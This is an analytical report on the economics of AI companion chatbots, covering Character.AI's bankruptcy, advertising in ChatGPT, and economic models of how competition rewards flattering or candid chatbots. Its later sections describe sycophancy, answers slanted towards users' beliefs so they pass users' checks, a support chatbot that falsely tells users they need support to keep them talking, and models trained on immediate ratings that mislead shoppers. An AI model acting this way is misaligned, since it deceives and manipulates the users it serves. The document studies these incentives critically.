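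Training a chatbot to refuse explicit sex seems easier than limiting how friendly it is. A developer can describe an explicit scene precisely enough to train against it or filter it. Friendliness has no similarly clear limit, because a chatbot that comforts a teenager after a bad exam uses the same warm tone a friend would.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version proves that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and leaves adults unprotected because the harm is profitable. The first claim is fair, since OpenAI can evidently tell its model not to claim feelings, and Kirk and colleagues found no gain in wellbeing from a chatbot that behaves as though it has them. But the teenage version doesn't show that profit is why adults get a different one. Adults may legitimately want a character that flirts or says it missed them, and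 a company can treat them differently from teenagers for that reason, as cinemas do. OpenAI also says its models shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

### Should adults be free to choose?

One argument for offering sexual chatbots is that adults are already allowed to buy erotic novels and watch pornography, and a story written with a chatbot involves no performer who could be coerced or underpaid. On this view, fantasy is a private matter, and a company that refuses to write a love scene for a 50-year-old is acting on its own discomfort rather than protecting her. Some people, such as those who have told nobody they are gay, have few other places to explore what they want. Refusal may also send users to less careful companies, since The Next Web notes that smaller and less scrutinised ones already serve this market.

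A handful of companies supply most of the world's chatbots, and one of them, Google, also runs one of the two main app stores. If all of them refused to offer sexual chatbots, adults would have little freedom to choose one in practice, even though a company like OpenAI declining to sell something is different from a government forbidding it.

Privacy is a reason both for and against offering sexual chatbots. It is a reason to leave adults' fantasies alone, but to keep minors out, an online service has to learn something about every user, either from their documents or from their behavior. A chatbot company may also hold the text of users' fantasies. An adult reveals much less by buying a novel in a bookshop.

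Altman's comparison with films addresses who should have access, but the main worry about adults is what happens once they start using a companion. Unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer and ends after two hours, a companion remembers what its user likes, and its maker can train it on whatever keeps people talking. The seller can also change the character overnight, as Replika's users learned. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports new research showing that some users grieve when an update alters a companion's personality. A customer who would grieve would find it hard to refuse a higher price or a worse contract, and consent given on the first day, before any attachment, doesn't settle whether the later terms are fair.

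Nobody knows how much dependence sexual conversation with chatbots causes. Cuban said so in 2025, and OpenAI gave this uncertainty as its reason for stopping. Participants' attachment grew in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, but the trial didn't cover sexual conversation. People who put freedom first conclude that nobody has shown enough harm to justify refusing adults. Others say companies should produce the evidence before selling to hundreds of millions of people. The second position is stronger for a chatbot that tells users it loves them and rewards daily visits, because the seller is deliberately creating the risk.

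It is much weaker for erotica itself. The harms to adults that OpenAI's advisers described come mostly from attachment, and a chatbot can write an explicit story without pretending to love the reader, just as it can foster dependence without sexual content. For adults, a chatbot that writes erotica is therefore easier to defend than a nonsexual companion that tells them it will be lonely tonight. A company could let verified adults write what they like while barring the chatbot from claiming to need them. That wouldn't satisfy people who want a lover more than a story, and the company would still have to solve the problem of checking ages.

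## Does an engaging chatbot make money?

Character.AI's users spent about two hours a day with its characters, but the company still went bankrupt in October 2026. Chai, which sells a similar product and openly trained it for engagement, says it takes in more than $100 million a year. Engagement can be profitable, but every message costs the seller money, so a company can make or lose the most on its most devoted users.

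### Profit per user

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the seller one cent in computing. A user who sends 200 messages a month costs $2 to serve and leaves the seller $18. A user who sends 3,000 costs $30, so the seller loses $10. Now suppose the service is free and advertising brings in two cents a message. The first user earns the seller $2 after computing costs, and the second earns it $30.

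These prices are invented, but companies do have unprofitable subscribers. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than the company expected. That summer, Anthropic put weekly limits on its subscriptions after a few customers ran its programming tool almost nonstop.

The result changes if computing gets cheaper. At a tenth of a cent per message, the light subscriber leaves $19.80 and the heavy one $17, so the seller no longer has much reason to mind heavy use. It then matters more how long each of them stays. If a subscriber has a chance q of cancelling each month, they stay for 1/q months on average, and the seller's total profit from them is:

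(monthly price − cost per message × messages per month) / q

Say the light user has a 20% chance of cancelling each month and the heavy user, who is more attached, has a 5% chance. On average, the light user then stays for 5 months and the heavy user for 20. The table uses the same lengths of stay for the free service.

| Way of charging, and computing cost per message | Light user, total profit | Heavy user, total profit |
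|---|---|---|
| Subscription, 1 cent | $90 | −$200 |
| Subscription, 0.1 cent | $99 | $340 |
| Advertising, 1 cent | $10 | $600 |
| Advertising, 0.1 cent | $19 | $1,140 |

When computing is expensive, the seller loses more money the longer the heavy subscriber stays. When it is cheap, the heavy subscriber is worth more than three times as much as the light one, because attached users take longer to cancel. Cheap computing therefore gives subscription sellers a reason to want attached users, though a user who stayed 20 months and wrote little would be even more profitable.

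The cost per message doesn't always fall, because companies often spend the savings on larger models and each message costs more as a role-play gets longer.

### What companion apps earn

Companion apps are a small but fast-growing business. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that they took in $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier (Ma, 2026, *State of AI Apps 2026*). Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that this was about 30% more than in the previous quarter. Revenue has also grown faster than the number of users, so revenue per user has risen.

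Appfigures, a rival analytics firm, estimated $82 million for the first half of 2025, according to Rijo. For the first half of 2026, it estimated $162.8 million for romantic and adult apps alone. The two firms define the category differently, so their totals don't match. Both estimate spending through app stores, which excludes advertising and web payments.

A few companion apps earn most of the money. Appfigures found 337 with revenue in mid-2025, and the top 10% earned 89% of the total. If that share held throughout the first half of the year, the other 300 or so apps earned about $9 million combined, or an average of roughly $30,000 each over the six months.

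The most popular apps don't always earn the most. In October 2024, Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* ranked Character.AI second among companion apps on Google Play by downloads but fourteenth by revenue. On Apple's App Store, it ranked fourth by downloads and sixth by revenue. According to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, Replika has far fewer users but earns more from each because it relies more on subscriptions. Replika also charges for emotional closeness, and its description of the Ultra plan, quoted in Ruchica S's *Always There. Yours for a Subscription*, promises "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection".

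Chai's figure of $100 million comes from the company's press release, PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026). The headline calls it annual recurring revenue, which usually means the latest month's recurring income multiplied by 12. According to the release, Chai has about 15 staff, which would make its revenue nearly $7 million per person. The release gives no figure for profit, and Apple was reviewing Chai's app at the time, so the company had reason to present itself well. Chai had earlier grown to about $40 million a year, which Sacra attributes partly to Chai's use of small models that are cheap to run.

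If Chai's figure is right, it earned considerably more than Character.AI ever did. Character.AI's best month, multiplied by 12, comes to $64 million.

### The rise of Character.AI

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public the following year. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. According to Futurism, the company and its investors promoted it as a "closed-loop" AI maker, one that could use its customers' conversations to improve its own models. On this view, heavy use was valuable even if it brought in little money, because it produced training data that competitors lacked.

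In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, rehired its founders and hired a fifth of its staff. Dominic Perella, who took over as chief executive, told the Financial Times that training leading models had become "insanely expensive", and the company stopped doing it. Capital Brief, summarising the interview, reports that Character.AI then had 20 million monthly users, mostly aged 13 to 25, and enough money for 18 months. The company had evidently not kept most of Google's payment, which presumably went to shareholders.

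That October, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families and several states followed. A year after her suit, the company began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, and over several months it ended their access altogether. Those users had helped make the service popular. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, writes that children had taken to it from its earliest days.

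Meanwhile the company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. To cut costs, it moved to cheaper processors and built on open-weight models instead of its own. Sacra reports that a technical change in January 2026 halved its cost per token.

### What bankrupted it

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The best evidence about why is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, its chief executive, who also works for the firm advising it on its finances. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) give these figures from it, all of them the company's own:

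| Per month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $13.8m | $10m | about $7m (average, January to August) |
| Subscriptions | $0.6m (January) | not given | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising | none | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |

Total revenue reached a record $5.3 million in August 2026. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

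Character.AI spent more on computing alone than it took in. From January to August, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, a total of $75.8 million. Even if revenue in every month had matched August's, it would have come to only $42.4 million. The company would have lost at least $33 million in those eight months even without legal costs.

Adams counted about 12 million monthly users, so computing cost only around 58 cents per user per month, but each user brought in even less, about 44 cents. Rijo points out that two hours of use a day is unusually high for any consumer app and made the service attractive to advertisers. If all 12 million users had spent two hours a day on it, the company would have earned less than a cent per hour of use. The true figure is higher, because many monthly users don't open an app every day, but it is still tiny.

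The same comparison can be made for single messages, though less reliably. Sacra reports that Character.AI handled more than a billion queries a day. At that rate, each query cost about 0.02 cents in computing and brought in about 0.008 cents from advertising. The computing cost is a small fraction of the one cent in the invented example. On these averages, an extra message from a free user still lost money, even with advertising. But an extra message may have cost less than the average, since some computing costs don't depend on use.

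Character.AI had about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024, only 0.7% of its 20 million monthly users. A free service with many young users was always likely to have few subscribers, and the company spent money on marketing to attract more. Subscription income more than quadrupled between January 2024 and August 2026, but it started too low for that growth to be enough.

Legal costs are harder to separate. Rijo reports that computing made up 45% of the company's costs. If that share covers January to August, total costs were about $125 million, of which about $49 million went to everything other than computing and staff, including legal bills, marketing and outside suppliers. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, interprets the filings to mean that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable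 even without them.

The lawsuits probably did more damage by frightening off investors. Adam Dunayer, the company's banker, told the court that another bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and investors from August 2025. Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) quotes his account of their feedback, which was that they admired the product and its engaged users, but "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". A banker trying to sell a company would rather blame its lawsuits than its product, so this account may flatter the business. It still fits what happened, because many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more. Koebler compares the company with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have repeatedly found new investors, and with Google and Meta, which can pay for chatbots out of their advertising profits.

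The ban on minors may explain only part of the fall in monthly users, from over 20 million, a figure Rijo still gives for May 2026, to about 12 million in the October filing. If both counts are right and use the same method, much of the fall came well after the company began restricting minors, and cheaper models or more advertising may have driven people away. Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026) reports that state attorneys general cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had declared themselves under 18. That number leaves out other countries and children who lied about their age, but includes accounts nobody was using.

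Revenue kept growing despite the loss of users, whatever its cause. Subscriptions and advertising both reached their highest levels in August 2026, long after the restrictions began. When the average user costs 58 cents and brings in 44, losing some users can even reduce the company's losses for a while. The ban may have hurt the company more by making it harder to tell investors that its audience would keep growing.

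On balance, Character.AI's computing costs made it dependent on investors, and lawsuits and regulators were much of the reason it couldn't find any. It acted before its money ran out. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, puts its cash at $59.4 million, enough to cover about seven more months of losses.

### The December auction

Disney opened the bidding with $20 million, but only for some legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. It didn't want to run the app, and it had already hired most of the staff. Without another buyer, the service would have closed.

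A company called Smirks and Pangs agreed in November to buy the app for $10 million, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Its winning bid at auction was over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney still gets its licence. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

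The two bids total about $52 million, a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The app's buyer is paying less than $3 per monthly user. The sale includes adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, so that people can carry on where they left off, but not the accounts of anyone under 18. The buyer is probably paying partly for the chat histories, because a long history is one of the few things that tie a user to this app. Smirks and Pangs will still have to bring computing costs below revenue, which the previous owners never managed.

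### Where the larger companies get their money

Ma reports that ChatGPT's mobile apps brought in nearly $1.3 billion in a single quarter, almost nine times what all companion apps earned in the first quarter of 2026. Capturing all of the spending in companion apps would have raised OpenAI's mobile revenue by about 12%, which helps explain why some of its investors saw little to gain from an adult mode.

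Anthropic depends more on business customers than OpenAI does, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic said in late 2025 that businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue. OpenAI's finance chief said in early 2026 that businesses supplied about 40% of its revenue, and expected their share to approach half by the end of the year. A business pays for finished work, and if it pays by the amount of text, a chatbot that rambles or invites more conversation raises its bill. A business may still reward flattery if its employees choose the tool they find most pleasant, but it has no reason to pay for employees to become attached to a chatbot.

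There is little evidence that companions brought customers to Grok, the obvious example of a general assistant that might have gained them this way. Ma describes the growth in Grok's mobile revenue as explosive but doesn't attribute it to companions, and describes Claude and Gemini the same way, though they grew without a flirtatious character. xAI also released its companion Ani within a week of Grok 4, then its most capable model, so either could have caused a rise in downloads that month. Two former employees estimated that sexual material accounts for most of Grok's traffic. Even if they are right, it may not account for most of the income, because free users who make pictures add to traffic and computing costs without paying for a subscription.

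To find out what Ani contributed, xAI would have to show the companion to a random group of new users and compare their subscription rate with that of new users who weren't shown it.

### What advertising changes

A chatbot company that sells advertising has a reason to prolong conversations if each extra message brings in more ad revenue than it costs. Character.AI may never have reached that point. A company with better advertising technology or cheaper models could reach it easily, and would then profit from every extra message, including ones the user later regrets.

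A company can also profit from conversations without placing advertisements in them. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see elsewhere on its apps, except in some regions and on some sensitive subjects. A chatty character is valuable to Meta partly because people give it this information. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a planned hiking trip may then see advertisements for boots on Instagram.

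OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. The advertisements are labelled and appear below an answer when something in the conversation matches a product. OpenAI promised that advertisers wouldn't influence answers or see conversations, and that users could turn off personalisation. It also said it wouldn't show advertisements to anyone it believed to be under 18, or beside conversations about health, mental health or politics.

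The last of these rules helps protect troubled users, because OpenAI earns nothing directly by prolonging a conversation about despair if that conversation can't carry an advertisement. Advertisers also pay most to reach people who are about to buy something, so one question about washing machines may earn OpenAI more than an evening of role-play. Advertising could therefore push a general assistant towards shopping more than towards companionship. But people who come to ChatGPT every day for company will probably ask it about washing machines too, so OpenAI can still gain from their attachment.

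OpenAI repeated at the time that it doesn't aim to maximise time spent in ChatGPT. But it does track return visits, and each one is now a chance to show an advertisement. Before 2026, a free user who came back every day cost OpenAI money until they subscribed. Advertising lets the company earn something from users who never subscribe.

There is no good public evidence so far that advertisements have changed what ChatGPT says. Outsiders would find such a change hard to detect, because free users and subscribers often get different models, so their answers could differ for reasons unrelated to advertising. Character.AI's record doesn't show whether advertising changes a chatbot's answers either, because the company introduced advertising at about the time it changed its models and restricted minors.

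*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers on 179 people. Many didn't recognise the recommendations as advertising, and people tended to prefer the answers that contained hidden advertisements. OpenAI keeps its advertisements outside the answer, so this isn't evidence about ChatGPT. But it suggests that a company that broke a promise to keep advertisements out of its answers might see no fall in its ratings.

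The market for advertising inside conversations is still small. Rijo cites a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 would go to ads beside AI content such as search summaries, rather than in chat.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, both beside and within its answers. It argued that even ads clearly separated from the answers would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. In Anthropic's example, when someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant that carries ads has an opportunity to sell them something as well as look into the cause.

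The argument is sound but incomplete, because subscriptions don't remove the incentive entirely. Once computing is cheap, a company that sells subscriptions also gains from users who are too attached to cancel. The promise also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic has far fewer free users to pay for and gets most of its income from businesses. Anthropic left itself room to reconsider and said it would explain why if it did.

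## When does competition reward a chatbot that is worse for its users?

Competition usually helps customers, because a firm that treats them badly loses them, but scholars disagree about whether this holds for products that exploit people's weaknesses. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on manipulative design, describes two views. Some scholars blame the power of a few large platforms, which leaves users without better alternatives. Others blame competition itself, because a firm that won't exploit its customers' biases may lose customers to one that will. Both can be right, as a simple hypothetical market shows.

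### Two chatbots and a choice

Suppose two companies each offer a free chatbot, one candid and one flattering. The candid chatbot gives every user 5 units of immediate appeal and 5 of later benefit, while the flattering one gives 7 and 1. If both kinds of value count equally, the candid chatbot is worth 10 units and the flattering one 8.

A user who gives later benefit a weight of w values the candid chatbot at 5 + 5w and the flattering one at 7 + w. She picks the flattering one when 7 + w is greater than 5 + 5w, which means when w is below 0.5. At w = 0.3, for example, she compares 7.3 with 6.5 and chooses flattery. At w = 0.8 she compares 7.8 with 9 and chooses candour. The companies' market shares therefore depend on how w varies among users:

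| Weights among 100 users | Choose candid | Choose flattering |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.4 | 0 | 100 |
| All at 0.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 people at 0.3, 30 at 0.8 | 30 | 70 |

If users are all alike, a slight change in how much they care about later benefits can move the whole market from one company to the other, but both companies can survive if users differ.

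In the last row, the candid company has 30 users. If it copies its rival, the two will split the market and it will have 50, but the 30 people who wanted candour will no longer have a candid chatbot to use. More competition can protect them. If the candid company had three flattering rivals with about 23 users each, it would do better to keep its 30 than to copy its rivals and get 25.

The candid company can also trade some later benefit for more appeal. A chatbot with 6 units of appeal and 3.5 of later benefit beats the flattering one for anyone who gives later benefit a weight above 0.4. If weights are evenly spread, this compromise wins the company 60 users instead of 50. Its original users get a slightly worse chatbot, while the ten who switch get a much better one than they had.

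Even a company with no rivals has a reason to make its chatbot flatter users, because the chatbot also competes with other ways of spending an evening. If watching television is worth 6 to everyone and weights are evenly spread, 80 out of 100 people would choose a candid chatbot over television, while all 100 would choose a flattering one.

Market shares don't show whether people have chosen well. A man who wants half an hour's amusement may fully understand what he is giving up, and a flattering chatbot serves him well. A woman who cares equally about now and later may wrongly believe that the flattering chatbot's later benefit is 4. She picks it because she expects a total benefit of 11, compared with 10 from the other chatbot, but she gets only 8. To the company, both look like satisfied customers. But the argument for respecting people's choices is much stronger in his case than in hers.

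### When a well-meaning company misreads its users

A company can make the same mistake about its users without any pressure from rivals. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay on its platform. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take it away.

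In their model, each user has a considered side and an impulsive side. The considered side gets an average value v from each item, which could be a video or a chatbot's reply, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it wants another with probability q. The impulsive side carries on with probability p, even if the considered side has had enough. This gives:

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

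expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part she merely drifts through. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that she wants five items on average and gains one unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down:

| Chance of carrying on by impulse (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
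|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

The platform sees session length double and takes this as a sign of success. Then the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p changes, the content that keeps people longest always gives them zero net value.

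Longer sessions can also mean the user is better off. If the platform instead makes its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 while p stays at zero, she again consumes ten items, but her net value is 10. Someone who sees only session length can't tell this case from the one in which she gets nothing.

Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the user's net value peaks at 6 when sessions are six items long. Sessions can keep growing to nearly 14 items, by which point her net value is back to zero. A warm, chatty manner might similarly improve a chatbot up to a point and then only prolong conversations.

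In this model, a better rival raises W, the value of doing something else. If W rises from 1 to 1.5, the user in the table stops visiting once sessions exceed about 6.7 items instead of 10. A good alternative therefore limits how much of her time the platform can waste. But this limit depends on people knowing roughly what a visit is worth to them, even if they can't stop once they have started. Someone who overestimates the value of a visit will keep coming back for longer.

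Sometimes one company's users benefit when a rival's product gets worse. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers an app that switches to extremely addictive content, so that people stay longer on each visit but visit less often. A competitor such as Instagram might respond by giving up profit to show fewer advertisements, and could cut them so much that people end up using it more than before.

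### Slanting answers to look reliable

A chatbot can win users by agreeing with them, even when they want only the truth. The tenant, for example, trusts a source more because it agrees with her about her lease. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) modelled news outlets whose readers also want the truth. The outlets slant their reports towards what readers already believe in order to seem accurate, and this can make everyone worse off.

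The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose the tenant is 80% sure she is right, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be perfect or merely good, where a good chatbot gets the right answer 90% of the time. A perfect chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time. A good one that answered honestly would agree 74% of the time, because it would sometimes be wrong. So if the chatbot agrees with her, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to 52%, and if it disagrees, the probability falls to 43%. When a good chatbot's evidence is against her, there is a 69% chance that she is wrong, but the chatbot would still look better to her if it agreed.

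Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when people get independent evidence of the truth, and find that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias. If two chatbots disagree about what a lease allows, the tenant has a reason to read it. But competition between chatbots may protect people less than competition between newspapers, because the tenant is likely to ask both chatbots the same hopeful question, and rival companies' chatbots tend to favour the user's view in much the same way.

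In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi get a different result for questions with numerical answers. They consider a user who knows how good the company says its model is, perhaps at mathematics, but not how good it is on her subject. She judges each answer by how likely a model as good as advertised would be to give it. During training, the company chooses how the model turns its evidence into an answer, with the aim of passing her test.

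In the paper's example, a user expects a tax bill of $1,000 and the model's evidence points to $2,000. A model as good as advertised would give its evidence almost full weight and answer $1,970. A weaker model should give its evidence less weight and answer $1,300. Cautious answers therefore suggest a weak model, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate. Checking by users reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The company would do best to answer about $1,540 if nobody checked, $1,360 if users checked a quarter of all answers, and $1,320 if they checked every one.

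The result changes when people mainly check answers that surprise them. Checks tend to expose a weak model because its answers are usually further from the truth. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers closer to what the user believes. In one example, users never check answers that match their expectations and check up to a quarter of surprising ones. The company then does best by moving about 85% of answers towards the user's belief and exaggerating the rest.

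In this model, the company gains nothing directly when its chatbot agrees with users, so the incentive to flatter them would remain even if developers stopped training on users' approval. The incentive disappears as the chatbot becomes as good on the user's subject as the company advertises. Rivals matter only because they make the company care about its reputation. Cheng and Reshidi assume how users check answers instead of observing it, and they offer no evidence that any company trains its models this way. They show that people who want accurate answers can encourage flattery through the way they check those answers.

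### Telling people they need support

A company could also mislead users about their own needs. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional support chatbot that detects whether its user needs support, while the user is unsure. The company earns more when users stay to talk, and a user stays only if she thinks her chance of needing support is at least x.

Suppose 30 of every 100 users need support, and x is 50%. Without any message, all users think they have a 30% chance of needing support, and they leave. The company gets the most engagement by having the chatbot tell all 30 of the users who need support, and 30 of the other 70, that they need it. Half of the 60 people who get this message really do need support, which is just enough to persuade them all to stay.

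The deception makes users worse off than an honest chatbot would. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that it doesn't make users worse off, but that is true only if the alternative is a chatbot that says nothing. In their model, a user gets x if she leaves when she is fine, 1 − x if she stays when she needs support, and nothing if she chooses wrongly. The average with the deceptive chatbot is 0.35, the same as with no message, so only the company benefits from what it knows about its users. An honest chatbot would keep only the 30 people who need support, and the average would be 0.5.

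The model has no rival company, but the comparison shows that an honest rival's chatbot would be worth more to users. They would switch to it if they could tell the two chatbots apart. Telling them apart would be hard, because a user who is told she seems low can't know from one conversation how often the chatbot says this to people who are fine.

Sceptical users are harder to mislead. If people stayed only when they thought there was at least a 75% chance that they needed support, the chatbot could mislead just 10 of the 70 who were fine. It also has to be more honest when people have some sense of their own state, because a false message is less convincing to someone who feels well. People who are unsure how they are doing have less of this protection and may be especially likely to turn to such a chatbot.

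### When a chatbot can treat each user differently

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most hopeful of these models. Several companies offer chatbots, each with its own agenda, and each user picks the one that helps her most. The model's main condition is that some positive combination of the companies' aims matches her interests, even if no single company's aims do.

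One company might want a user to get good advice and buy its phones, while another might want her to get good advice and avoid those phones. If we add their aims together, the opposing aims about phones cancel out, leaving the shared aim of good advice.

Collina and colleagues prove that competition serves every user well if companies can treat each user differently. When no company can gain by changing its own chatbot, each user does nearly as well as she would with a chatbot that used the information all the companies share purely to help her. If she were doing much worse, at least one company would gain by offering her that chatbot, because she would choose it.

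The guarantee can fail when each company has to give everyone the same chatbot. Suppose one company gains 1 unit if Ann learns the answer to a question and 2 if Ben doesn't. Its rival gains 1 if Ben learns the answer and 2 if Ann doesn't. Either company would gain 1 and lose 2 by telling both people, so both companies may withhold the answer. With personalised chatbots, the first company would tell Ann and the second would tell Ben.

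Personalisation also protects existing users when new ones arrive. A company that gives everyone the same chatbot might withhold useful information from its existing customers to influence the new group, but it has no need to do this if it can set separate policies for different users.

Collina and colleagues checked part of their theory against opinion surveys, using demographic groups to represent users and language models to represent companies. Mixtures of several models' answers matched the groups' opinions better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. This suggests that existing models may differ enough for the theory's main condition to hold approximately. The comparison didn't test whether competition has the predicted effect, because the models weren't competing.

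The theory also assumes that people correctly judge which chatbot is best for them. If they don't, personalisation could do harm. A company could flatter users who like flattery and be candid with those who would object, so critics of flattery would see little to complain about. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users, and the chatbots learned to treat users differently in much this way.

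### What decides whether competition helps

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models platforms that compete to recommend things to a user, and splits the effect of competition into the gain from having more options and the loss from platforms' misleading reports about them. A new option helps only if it is better than the best one already available. In the invented market, someone using the flattering chatbot gains 2 units if they recognise that a candid newcomer is better and switch to it, while someone who mistakenly leaves the candid chatbot for a flattering newcomer loses 2 units.

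Foresight probably matters most, because someone who doesn't expect flattery to harm her has no reason to look for an alternative. Most of these models assume that users have considerable foresight. Pahuja and colleagues assume that users know how often the chatbot misleads people, and Cheng and Reshidi assume that they know the company's policy for answers. Experiments suggest that many users understand much less, so they may fare worse than the models predict. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides a partial test. Frequent AI users seemed better at allowing for the AI's slant, and participants showed no preference for consulting the chatbot on the decisions where it did least to correct their initial leanings.

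For competition to reward a better chatbot, people also have to be able to recognise it. In the same experiment, the more sycophantic version gave fewer facts and fewer correct answers, yet participants rated it almost as useful. Users should find it easier to judge a chatbot's advice on a tax bill than its advice on a quarrel. The tax office will eventually correct a mistake in the bill, but nobody finds out what an apology would have achieved.

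Switching is the least tested condition. Conlon and Schwardmann let people ask for a different chatbot without penalty after a few minutes' conversation, which is much easier than leaving a companion of two years. In the invented market, a user who discovers her mistake gains 2 units by moving to the candid chatbot. If she loses 3 units by giving up her chat history and a familiar character, she will stay. Companies then compete mainly for new users, who choose on first impressions, and a friendly manner has its biggest advantage in the first conversations.

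There is more evidence that users differ in what they prefer. In the experiment that let people compare affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, nearly half preferred the neutral or challenging one. If people chose products the same way, a company could attract a large share of the market without flattering users. But users might have trouble finding its chatbot, because they would need to know before signing up which one would challenge them.

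The invented market also rests on the assumption that flattery adds immediate appeal, which seems true only up to about the level chatbots have already reached. Competition should therefore discourage companies from making their chatbots much more candid, but it should not push them to make the chatbots more flattering. This fits the flat trend in sycophancy that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

That trend could mean that competition has never rewarded flattery, or that it has already pushed every company to the level of flattery users like best. The second explanation better explains why all the models lean towards the user, although companies that train their models in similar ways could produce the same lean without any pressure from rivals.

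## What could make user wellbeing pay?

A company that makes its chatbot more candid, or quicker to let users end a conversation, risks losing users to a rival that doesn't. It might make these changes anyway if it judged its products differently, if courts made companies pay heavily for harm, or if the law required its rivals to do the same.

### Asking users later

The cheapest remedy is to ask people about a conversation after they have seen how things turned out. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated chatbots with a friendly manner more highly, but the gap shrank with use, so a company that waited for later ratings would have less reason to favour that manner.

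In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in training, using chatbots that advised shoppers in a simulated marketplace. Models trained on immediate ratings learned to please shoppers with misleading advice. Models trained on ratings given after raters saw a simulation of the advice's consequences helped people more, and people also rated them higher. But people may never find out whether advice about a quarrel with a flatmate was good, whereas they can tell fairly soon after a purchase.

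A company can also combine later approval with retention. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who try version A return the next week, and 80% of those say their time was well spent. For version B, 66 return and 70% say so. B retains more users, but A has more satisfied returning users, 48 compared with about 46. YouTube uses a related measure called "valued watchtime". In 2021 its engineering chief, Cristos Goodrow, explained that the company asks some viewers to rate videos, counts only time spent on those rated four or five stars, and trains a model to predict how other viewers would rate videos.

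People can repeat their first mistake when they rate a chatbot later, though. In the three-week trial that compared affirming and neutral chatbots, people with the affirming one kept rating it as more helpful. The man who went to the pub may still think a week later that his chatbot was right about the plumber, and a survey of users would leave out his flatmate.

Wellbeing questionnaires would catch some of what ratings miss, but the effects are so small that a company would need many users to detect them. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires about 16/d² people per version of the chatbot, or 6,400 people for a difference of 0.05. Detecting a change in severe harm takes far more people. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, detecting a rise of one fifth takes roughly 600,000 people per version. No university could run that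 trial, but two groups of that size would be about 0.15% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

### Letting the answers stop a launch

Better measurements don't help if a company ignores them when acting on them would reduce visits. In 2020 the New York Times reported that Facebook had asked users which posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to show fewer of the bad ones. This made people open the app less often, so Facebook settled for a weaker version.

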